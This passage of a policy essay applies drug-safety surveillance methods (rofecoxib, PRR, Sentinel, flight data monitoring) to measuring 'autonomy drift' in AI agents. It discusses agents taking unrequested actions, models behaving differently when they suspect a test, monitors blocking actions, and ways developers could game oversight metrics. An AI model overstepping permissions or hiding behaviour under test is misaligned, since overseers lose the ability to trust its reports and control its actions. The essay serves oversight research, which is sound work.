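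Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen and had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether rofecoxib was dangerous or naproxen was beneficial. A proportional reporting ratio (PRR) has the same weakness because it compares products with each other rather than with a fixed standard.

A later trial, APPROVe, did use a placebo. It tested whether rofecoxib would prevent new bowel polyps in about 2,600 people with a history of them. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval. In the *Lancet* in 2005, the FDA's David Graham and his co-authors estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart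 disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because it applies risks from trials to the whole country's use of the drug.

Individual doctors didn't raise the alarm about rofecoxib because nobody could notice the extra clotting events from one practice. At the APPROVe rates, a doctor with 50 patients on the drug would see a clotting event about every 16 months, compared with about every two and a half years if the same patients were on placebo. Each patient would also have had other risk factors that could explain the event.

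Better statistics might not have helped much either. Rofecoxib multiplied the risk by about 1.9. If the event's share of reports had risen in the same proportion, the PRR would have been just below the usual threshold of 2. The European Medicines Agency has instead used a rule, set out in its study register, that requires only three reports and a PRR whose 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) has a lower end above 1. That rule can pick up a smaller increase, but only if doctors report enough of the cases.

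Most autonomy drift resembles the heart attacks caused by rofecoxib, in that each extra event looks like an ordinary one. AI agents routinely send emails, move files and accept calendar invitations. An office assistant that goes from 10 unprompted emails a week to 20 has doubled its rate, roughly the same increase that rofecoxib caused in clotting events. A user might report the first unprompted email she notices, but she is unlikely to report the twentieth.

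Some overreach is more like thalidomide. The false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police was so strange that one account was enough to establish that a new kind of problem existed. A reporting scheme could be very good at collecting such cases.

AI users can identify the cause of an event more easily than Merck's doctors could. A heart attack may have nothing to do with a painkiller, whereas an email in the agent's outbox came from the agent. A single AI report is therefore more informative than a single drug report. But knowing the cause isn't enough to establish drift, which requires evidence that the agent sends such emails more often than its predecessor did.

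### How reports change when behaviour doesn't

Publicity is the best-known distortion. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was linked to severe muscle breakdown and left the market in 2001, reports of the same reaction to other statins increased. In the AI example, suppose a newspaper describes the release's out-of-scope actions and users send in 60 more reports of actions that happened before the article. The release then has 90 such reports out of 560, and its PRR rises from 3.0 to 8.0 with no change in its behaviour. Cutroneo and colleagues add that recent studies have found publicity less of a problem for signal detection than researchers had feared.

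Publicity may distort incident reporting more for AI, because it also affects the companies. Anthropic began reading through its evaluation transcripts after the Hugging Face attack became public. A chart of disclosed incidents by month would therefore show a steep rise in the second half of 2026, partly because developers had started looking for them.

Reporting also changes with a product's age. Reports on some new drugs peak within about 18 months of approval and then fall, a pattern called the Weber effect, though not every drug follows it. Doctors pay attention to what is new and later stop reporting what they have come to expect. If all kinds of reports rise and fall together, the PRR doesn't change, which is an advantage over a simple count. But the PRR can mislead when people tire of reporting one thing sooner than another. A user may complain about unprompted emails in the first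 month, then get used to them by the third but still report crashes. The share of out-of-scope reports then falls, and the release appears to have become more obedient.

Duplicates matter most when numbers are small. FAERS contains what Cutroneo and colleagues call "extreme" duplicates, and some remain after software removes those it can recognise. The screening rule requires at least three cases to guard against flukes, but three people can report the same event. For example, the testing company, the model's developer and Epoch AI could each have reported the first probing of Epoch AI's website.

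Even with perfect matching, someone has to decide what to count. That episode could count as one event, as 40 (one for each agent) or as more than 36,000 (one for each request). Changing the counting rule between two releases would create a large but false trend.

Changing definitions have the same effect. Drug regulators use a standard dictionary of reactions but still have to judge when two terms mean the same thing. The European Medicines Agency treats terms as synonyms if a person reporting on a single patient, without a specialist's opinion, could not be expected to choose between them. AI has no comparable dictionary. Before October 2026, a company might have filed an unrequested payment under "malfunction". Now that federal guidance has defined a control incident, it might file the same kind of payment under that heading instead. A custodian could recode its old reports to match only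 if it had kept the descriptions as well as the labels.

Comparing minor events with serious ones can go wrong in similar ways. Safety engineers have long used fixed ratios, such as Heinrich's one major injury for every 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury, to argue that counting small events helps to predict large ones. The textbook chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* tests the idea on American railways between 1997 and 2000. Railway employees on duty had 119 deaths and 33,738 reported injuries, or one death for every 284 injuries. Contractors had 31 deaths and 1,466 reported injuries, or one for every 47. The difference could mean that contractors did more dangerous work, or that they were more reluctant to report minor injuries such as a sprained wrist.

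The chapter also describes a study of confidential reports from Scottish railway staff. Technical faults made up 21% of the causes behind near misses but only 1% of those behind unsafe acts, such as a driver carrying out a brake test incorrectly. More than half of the causes of unsafe acts were problems with management or organisation. The study covered only 165 reports, but it suggests that one kind of minor event can be a poor guide to another. By the same reasoning, a count of blocked network connections may be of little use for estimating how often agents send unwanted emails.

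### What ASRS's counts can and cannot show

NASA warns people who use ASRS data that voluntary reports "cannot be considered a measured random sample of the full population of like events". In NASA's example, ASRS receives several thousand reports a year of pilots straying from their assigned altitude, which could be more than half of all such errors or a small fraction of them. The FAA also does not certify the accuracy of the data in the copy it offers to researchers.

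An online reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, says that people commonly treat ASRS data as statistically valid when the data demonstrably are not.

A count of reports gives a minimum number of events. If 40 crews report that they misread the same chart, and the analysts have merged duplicates and believe the accounts, then at least 40 crews misread it. That is enough reason to redraw the chart, whether the true figure is 50 or 5,000. The minimum is much less useful for detecting drift. If reports rise from 40 one year to 80 the next, at least 80 events happened in the second year, but the first year may have had 1,000. As the under-reporting studies found, the proportion of events that people report can be very low, and it can change from year to year.

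### Stopping and restarting a drug

Once a signal looks real, a regulator asks whether the drug caused the event. Specialists read the cases and consider the timing, the patient's other illnesses and anything else that might explain what happened. Ball and Dal Pan wrote in 2022 that this still depended mainly on expert judgement. It was hard to automate because nobody had described in enough detail how experts combine the facts. In one comparison they cite, a program's assessments of causation matched those of Roche's safety staff with a score of 0.71, where 1.0 would be complete agreement.

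The most persuasive evidence in a single case often comes from stopping the drug and starting it again. If a rash fades within days of the last tablet, that is a positive dechallenge. If it returns when the patient resumes the tablets, that is a positive rechallenge, and coincidence becomes a much less likely explanation.

Often the test isn't possible. No responsible doctor would restart a drug after liver failure to find out whether the drug had caused it. Stopping rofecoxib couldn't reverse a heart attack, and restarting it would have shown little, because most people who took it never had one. The method works best for reactions that are quick, reversible and fairly certain to recur.

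### Rerunning a recorded task

Unlike a doctor, an investigator with an AI agent can restore the mailbox and files to their state before the task that went wrong, then give exactly the same task to the old release and the new one. Neither run uses up the evidence, so she can repeat both as often as her resources allow.

She can also change one thing at a time. Suppose an office assistant has started to send emails that it used to leave as drafts, and both the model and its permission settings changed in the same week. She runs the recorded task 200 times in each combination, with these invented results:

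| | Old permissions | New permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | sent without asking in 20 runs | 58 runs |
| New model | 22 runs | 61 runs |

The permissions account for nearly all the increase. A custodian with only users' reports would have seen complaints rise after the new model arrived and might well have blamed the model.

Repeated runs are necessary because an agent's output is partly random. If the old release sends the email in 10% of runs and the new one in 20%, a single run of each will most likely show no difference, and about one time in 12 only the old release will send it. With 200 runs of each, a conventional statistical test would detect a difference of this size about four times in five. Detecting rarer behaviour takes many more runs, because the rule of three applies to reruns as it does to drug trials.

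Restoring the environment is hard. A website that the agent visited in June may have a new layout by September, and the colleague who answered its first email will not answer 200 more. The investigator usually has to replace both with recordings or a simulation. If the new release takes a step that the old one never took, a recording will contain no response to it.

A simulation also raises the problem of test awareness. A model may behave differently when it has worked out that it is in a test. If releases differ in how often they work it out, the comparison can point the wrong way. Suppose both releases act without asking in only 5% of runs when they suspect a test. When they don't suspect one, the old release does so in 20% of runs and the new one in 30%. The old release suspects a test one time in five and the new one four times in five. The old release's measured rate is then

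0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%,

and the new release's is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

The test shows a large improvement, but customers get an agent that acts without being asked 50% more often than the last one. Tests built from recordings of real work are harder to recognise as tests than those built from invented tasks, but they don't fully solve the problem.

The old release may also be gone. Outsiders can usually run a commercial model only on the developer's computers and for as long as the developer offers it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which makes later reruns possible, but only with Anthropic's help. A regulator could require developers to keep retired releases available to investigators for a few years. A cheaper precaution would be to run a standard set of recorded tasks on every release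 while it is in service and store the results.

A set of tasks rerun with the same settings would measure drift in the model better than any number of user reports could, but it would miss the other ways autonomy grows. If users switch off approval prompts or start to hand over day-long jobs, rerunning last year's hour-long task with last year's settings will give the same result as before.

### What a report has to record

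These inferences are possible only if the report identifies exactly which AI system was running. Drug regulators face a similar problem with biological medicines, which come from living cells and can vary between batches. European rules therefore call for reports about them to include the brand name and batch number. The European Medicines Agency notes that a sudden change in how often people report problems with a medicine may point to a manufacturing fault, which investigators can trace only if they know which batch each patient received.

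An AI product can change more often than a medicine and with less notice. A developer may update the model behind an unchanged product name, and the business that deploys it may rewrite the instructions on the same afternoon. A report that investigators could use for a rerun would need at least:

- the exact version of the model, not only the product's name
- the operator's instructions and the user's request
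- the tools the agent could use, with their versions
- its permissions, including which approval prompts were on
- what the agent read and did, in order, with times

Most users could supply only their own request. The software could attach the rest automatically when the user presses a "report" button, if the operator agrees and the log leaves out what the custodian doesn't need. Developers already have most of this information for their own agents, but Manifold's review found that public accounts of incidents seldom give even the exact version.

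People are most likely to leave out permissions, which seem like background. But if a report of an unrequested payment omits whether the user had required approval for payments or had waived it the week before, an analyst can't tell overreach from autonomy that the user allowed, and a rerun might test the wrong settings.

### How long a signal takes

Rofecoxib's five years on sale were fairly typical. In a 2017 *JAMA* study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a boxed warning on the label or a public safety communication. The median time from approval to the first such action was 4.2 years.

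Few AI releases stay in service for as long as a drug regulator typically takes to act on one medicine. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to software developers for less than five months, from February to July 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 16 months, from June 2024 to October 2025. At that pace, three models in succession could come and go before the regulator acted. According to the European Medicines Agency, validation studies of signal detection have tested monthly screening. On that schedule, GPT-4.5 would have been screened about four times.

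The comparison is a little unfair to AI. Part of the delay with drugs comes from waiting for enough people to take them and, in cases like rofecoxib, for the harm to develop. An AI agent can carry out millions of tasks in its first week, and an unrequested email is visible at once. The screening rule doesn't need many reports either. If the new release in the earlier example had only 100 reports, six of them about out-of-scope actions, it would still have met the rule's criteria. A popular product might reach that number in days.

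Investigation would take time because the custodian has to remove duplicates, ask the operator for settings, obtain the transcript and arrange the reruns. The developer may have replaced the release before anyone finishes. The finding would still matter if the next release behaved the same way, which the custodian could check with a rerun on that release. The custodian should therefore keep a retired release's reports and test results as a baseline for judging later releases.

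## Usage records and the measurement of rates

To find out whether a new release acts without approval more often than the last one, a custodian has to know how much people used each, and reports don't contain that information. Drug regulators and airlines had the same problem, and both added active surveillance, which means searching routine records for events instead of waiting for someone to report them.

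### Sentinel

American health insurers have records of which drugs their members collect and when they go into hospital, because insurers pay the bills. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a monitoring system that uses such records, and this system became Sentinel. According to DIA Global Forum's *FDA's Sentinel System*, by 2019 Sentinel had information on more than 300 million patients and was still receiving new data on 70 million of them.

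The insurers and health systems that take part keep their own records, and each converts a copy into a common format so that one program can run on all of them. To answer a question, the Sentinel Coordinating Center sends each organisation a program. The organisation reviews the program, runs it on its own records, checks the results and returns them over a secure network (Sentinel Coordinating Center, 2016). The centre then adds up the results, so the FDA sees totals and not anyone's medical file.

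After doctors sent in many reports of serious bleeding in patients taking dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in October 2010 as an alternative to warfarin, the FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to investigate. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Mary Ross Southworth and her FDA colleagues compared new users of the two drugs. About 10,600 people on dabigatran had 16 hospital stays for stomach or bowel bleeding, or 1.6 per 100,000 days of treatment. About 43,500 people on warfarin had 160, or 3.5 per 100,000 days. Bleeding inside the skull was also rarer on dabigatran, at 0.8 per 100,000 days compared with 2.4 on warfarin. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and seldom bothered to report it, so the reports had made dabigatran look worse by comparison.

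This comparison did not adjust for differences between the patients, such as age. In May 2014 the FDA announced a study that did, covering more than 134,000 Medicare patients aged 65 or over. Dabigatran still caused less bleeding inside the skull, but major stomach and bowel bleeding was now more common, at 34.2 cases per 1,000 patients a year against 26.5 in the comparison group. Rates are better evidence than counts of reports, but comparing them can still give the wrong answer if the patients in the two groups differ.

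Insurance records also miss anything that doesn't produce a bill. The FDA tracks the safety questions that Sentinel's data can't answer, including some about pregnancy. To widen the range of questions it can answer, it has added networks that link bills to medical records. *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)* describes a commercial network covering 21 million people and an academic network covering 4.5 million, which also stores doctors' free-text notes.

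### Flight data and ASIAS

Airlines record nearly everything an aircraft does. In flight operational quality assurance (FOQA), an airline copies data from its recorders after routine flights and uses software to find moments when a value passed a set limit, such as an approach flown too fast at 500 feet. The crew may not have considered the event important. Because the software also checks flights that went well, the airline can calculate that, for example, 3% of its approaches were too fast, whereas ASRS reports show only how many pilots wrote in about one.

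FOQA data could easily be used to punish pilots. A federal regulation, 14 C.F.R. § 13.401, therefore bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme in enforcement actions against the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

One airline's data may not be enough to reveal a rare hazard. NBAA, the business aviation association, says many operators don't generate enough data to understand their own risks. In October 2007 the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The non-profit MITRE safeguards the airlines' data and analyses it together with weather, radar and other records. As Rosenkrans describes it, each airline signs an agreement giving analysts network access to its flight data and staff safety reports, with identities removed, and gets back benchmarks to compare itself against. Mark's *NBAA Encourages Members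 to Participate in Safety Data Sharing* reports that 47 airlines, 88 business operators and 12 universities were taking part about 11 years after the launch.

The protection that persuades airlines to join also limits how the government can use the data. In *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, the Transportation Department's Inspector General complained that FAA inspectors still had limited access to the system.

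### What a denominator changes

Suppose users report 200 cases of overreach in a year with 1 million AI sessions, and 600 the next year, when there are 4 million sessions. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 2.0 to 1.5 per 10,000 sessions, so the increase doesn't show that the product got worse. The increase still matters because three times as many people may have been affected by an unwanted email or payment.

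Dividing reports by sessions doesn't correct for under-reporting, though. If users reported one case in ten in the first year and one in twenty in the second, the true counts were 2,000 and 12,000, and the true rate rose from 20 to 30 per 10,000 sessions while the reported rate fell. Sentinel and FOQA avoid much of this problem by taking the events and the denominator from the same records.

The measured change also depends on the choice of denominator. If the reported rate per session fell by a quarter from the first year to the second, while the average session grew from 10 actions to 30, the rate per action fell by three-quarters. An engineer judging the model would probably want the rate per action, while a customer deciding whether to delegate a job would want the rate per session.

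### When the work changes

The 2013 dabigatran comparison did not adjust for differences between the patients, and a comparison of AI releases can mislead in a similar way if it ignores the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent oversteps in 1 of every 10,000 short tasks and 10 of every 10,000 long ones. If 10% of tasks are long, the overall rate is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per 10,000.

If users then hand over more long jobs, so that 40% of tasks are long, it becomes

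0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 per 10,000.

The agent is as obedient as before on both kinds of task. The last row of the table shows that the opposite can also happen.

| Period | Overreach per 10,000 short tasks | Overreach per 10,000 long tasks | Share of long tasks | Overall rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Second, same agent | 1 | 10 | 40% | 4.6 |
| Third, worse agent | 2 | 20 | 10% | 3.8 |

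Between the second and third periods the agent becomes twice as likely to overstep on every kind of task, and the overall rate falls.

Epidemiologists deal with this by applying each period's rates to one fixed mix, a method called standardising. With the first period's mix, the three results are 1.9, 1.9 and 3.8, and the agent's decline is obvious.

It is debatable whether the rise from 1.9 to 4.6 counts as drift, but it seems right to call it drift in the product's use and not in the model's behaviour. A developer would say it isn't drift, because the model didn't change and users chose to give it harder work. But nobody planned the rise, and the product now takes unauthorised actions more than twice as often. The obvious response to drift in a model's behaviour is to retrain the model, while the obvious response to drift in use is to tighten permissions for long tasks. A custodian should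 publish both the overall and the standardised rate, because a developer that published only the standardised rate could report no change for years while the number of unauthorised actions grew.

### Five measures for a Sentinel-like system

A custodian could send every developer the same query, as the FDA does with insurers, and ask for five figures on each release. Each figure would need a breakdown by type and length of task.

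| Measure | How to calculate it | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Working time between human inputs | Minutes and number of actions from one human input to the next, for the median and the longest one in 1,000 | A faster model does more in the same time |
| Actions approved automatically | Share of consequential actions that no person approved, divided into those that software checked and those that nothing checked | Extra prompts that users accept without reading |
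| Irreversible actions | Payments, sent messages and permanent deletions per 10,000 actions, and the share that no person approved | A move from coding to office work |
| User interruptions | Share of the agent's working periods that the user cut short, with the reason | Users who stop watching interrupt less |
| Confirmed overreach | Cases per 10,000 tasks that a reviewer has confirmed | A better monitor finds more cases |

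No single measure is enough. Fewer interruptions could mean that the agent makes fewer mistakes or that nobody is checking its work. If interruptions fall while working time and confirmed overreach rise, the second explanation is more likely.

Confirmed overreach takes the most work to collect. Reviewers could start from the federal definition of a control incident, but would also have to record smaller cases that aren't "significant". Cases are also rare. Reviewers would need about 70,000 tasks from each release to have a four in five chance of telling a rate of 1.9 per 10,000 from one of 4.6, and would expect to find about 13 cases at the lower rate and 32 at the higher. Software would have to read the transcripts first and pass on the suspicious ones. If that software catches half of all overreach one year and 80% the next, the measured rate rises by 60% with no change in the agents. NIST,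 NSA and CISA include validating monitors among their ten recommended practices, and a developer could do this by planting known cases among the transcripts and counting how many the software finds.

Developers often introduce a release gradually, which can simplify the comparison because for a few weeks some users have the new version and others still have the old one. If the developer assigns users at random, the two groups should have the same mix of tasks and the same habits, so any difference in the five measures should come from the release.

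### Anthropic's first figures

Developers have already published versions of several of these measures. The most detailed early example is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which used two sets of records. One came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The other was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) by agents that other businesses had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could see each of these actions but could not reliably link them into sessions. Claude classified the records so that no employee had to read customers' work.

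The median turn in Claude Code, meaning the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop, lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product contributed. If so, a test of each new model would have missed much of the change.

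After mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the new users changed the overall figures. This is another example of the task-mix problem. Comparing only people who had used the product since October would have helped to test that explanation.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more willing to use automatic approval from the start.

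In the sample from other businesses' agents, 0.8% of actions (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is an upper limit, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Claude also could not always tell a real action from a test, or determine whether a person reviewed the work later. The sample counts actions, not customers, so an agent that edits one file 200 times carries far more weight than one that sends a single invoice.

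### Longer tasks at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI published comparable records on Codex, its agent for coding and office work, in June 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. That share had reached 25.6%, according to *AI agents are here for real this time* (Axios, 2026). More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

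The eight-hour figure is a poor measure of drift for two reasons. It relies on a model's estimate of how long a person would need, rather than on how long the agent worked without anyone intervening. The share of users with at least one long task also rises whenever people use the product more. If 1% of requests are long, someone who makes 5 requests has about a 5% chance of including a long one, and someone who makes 50 has about a 39% chance. The share of requests that are long would be more informative.

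Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude took about 10 actions per instruction. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. These figures are averages for the whole period, so they don't show a trend, but they would make a good baseline.

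The mix of work in the study also changed quickly. Over the seven months from October to April, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while writing and data analysis together doubled to about 20%. Any comparison of autonomy between those two months would have to adjust for this change. Anthropic left out sessions that run without a person at the keyboard. It says these are a substantial share of activity, and they are presumably the most autonomous.

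### Approval as a habit and then a default

Users' settings provide the clearest published sign of drift. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of the agent's requests for permission. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Each user made these changes separately, and nobody at Anthropic announced them.

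Anthropic responded by replacing most prompts with a classifier that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. This "auto mode" became the default on several plans from 14 August 2026, and in October the company said it would extend it to most of its Claude apps. Because the company announced the switch, it is a planned rise in autonomy rather than drift. The switch would still have sharply raised the share of actions that no person approved in mid-August, and a reader who didn't know the date of the change might have blamed the model. The second measure should therefore distinguish actions that software checked from those that were not checked at all.

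A measure that treats every click on a permission prompt as human oversight would probably overstate how much oversight there is. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, though, so they may have been less careful than usual.

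Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, using sessions from May and June that its safety software had flagged and that came from accounts sharing their data. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often such actions occur across all sessions. If the software flagged 1,000 of every million manual sessions and 3,000 of every million auto-mode sessions, there would be 63 harmful sessions per million with manual approval and 72 in auto mode, reversing the ranking. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish how many sessions per million it flagged in each mode.

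Anthropic's figures on its own staff's agents have a better denominator. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a monitor checked every action before it ran in August 2026 and blocked one in 47,000 of more than 1 billion decisions, or more than 21,000 actions that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. The blocking rate could be useful to track over time if Anthropic also reported each change to the monitor, though it doesn't directly measure what customers' agents do.

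### Checking the developers' figures

The Next Web pointed out that every number in the Codex study came from the company that sells Codex. Anthropic's figures also come from the company selling the product. Sentinel has less of this problem because the insurers that run its queries don't make the drugs. An AI developer running a custodian's query would be counting the faults of its own product.

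Common definitions would leave the companies less discretion. OpenAI counts tasks by how long a person would need and Anthropic counts minutes of running time, so nobody can compare the two products. A custodian that wrote the query itself would get the same quantity from both. *Transparency, reproducibility, and replicability of pharmacoepidemiology studies in a distributed network environment* (2024) describes how Sentinel converts every partner's data to one format and checks its quality before any query runs. AI companies would likewise need to agree on basic matters, such as whether a command that edits 50 files counts as one action or 50.

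An auditor could then test whether the developer had applied the definitions honestly by recomputing the figures from a random sample of raw logs. She could also open accounts as an ordinary customer, run 1,000 sessions in which she knew exactly what the agent had done without approval, and check whether the developer's query counted those sessions correctly.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give outside evaluators working within the company access to systems and data, and to let them monitor measures like those in the paper. An earlier METR study, published in November 2026, gives some idea of what to expect. It examined how fast Anthropic's development was accelerating, and the company supplied internal data and interviews for it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development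 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster.

That defence is stronger for research methods than for autonomy figures. A competitor couldn't learn how to build anything from a rise in unapproved payments from 2% to 4% of the total. It might learn how well a product is selling from raw volumes, so a custodian could see the counts and publish only the rates. The Sentinel Initiative (2024) lists institutions' proprietary interests, as well as patients' privacy, among the things Sentinel's design protects.

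Running queries where the data sit also answers much of the privacy objection, because customers' emails never leave the developer. But a program still has to read the emails to classify them, and a total that covers only one or two customers may expose those customers. Anthropic's February study left out groups of actions that came from too few customers. This rule is sensible, but it hides new and unusual uses, where a problem might first appear. Relying on consent can also skew the data. The Codex task-length figures came from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data, and people who refuse may delegate different work.

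### Agents that the records miss

Even honest figures from every large developer would leave gaps. Developers can't see agents that people run on their own computers using freely available models, and they keep no logs for some business customers. If the users who give agents the most autonomy moved to these unmonitored systems, average autonomy on the monitored products would fall while overall autonomy rose.

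The businesses that use agents could fill part of the gap. A bank might run agents from three developers and log every payment they made. Like an insurer in Sentinel, it has no product of its own to defend, and it can see what happened after the agent finished. This kind of measurement is already possible on a small scale. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, measures the length of Claude Code's turns from usage records and combines these measurements with data on finished software. Jellyfish is a vendor with its own product to promote, but it didn't build the agent. One business would rarely have the 70,000 tasks per release that a comparison of overreach might need, so a custodian would have to pool records from many businesses, as MITRE does with airlines.

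### Measures that become targets

Once regulators or customers judge a product by a number, its developer has a reason to improve that number in the easiest way. An agent that works for 40 minutes without human input could stop every 10 minutes to ask whether to continue. Its measured working time would fall by three-quarters, and most users would click "yes" without looking. A developer could also reduce interruptions by making the stop button harder to find.

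*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) examines a similar problem with a different quantity, the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. In its basic scheme, companies log every computing job and publish a summary. The paper concludes that a company determined to cheat could defeat this scheme, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If audits of autonomy figures were as accurate, a developer could not hide a doubling. It might still hide a 3% rise in each release, which would compound to a doubling after about 24 releases, so auditors would need a fixed baseline here too.

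Penalties make gaming more tempting, which is one reason the FAA promises not to punish airlines based on their flight data. A custodian could respond to a rise in autonomy by asking questions, and penalize only false figures. It could also collect some data that developers don't know in advance it will use. For the agent that asks every 10 minutes, it would need only the time between each question and the user's click. If most people answer within a second, they aren't checking the work, and the custodian can count the whole 40 minutes as unsupervised.
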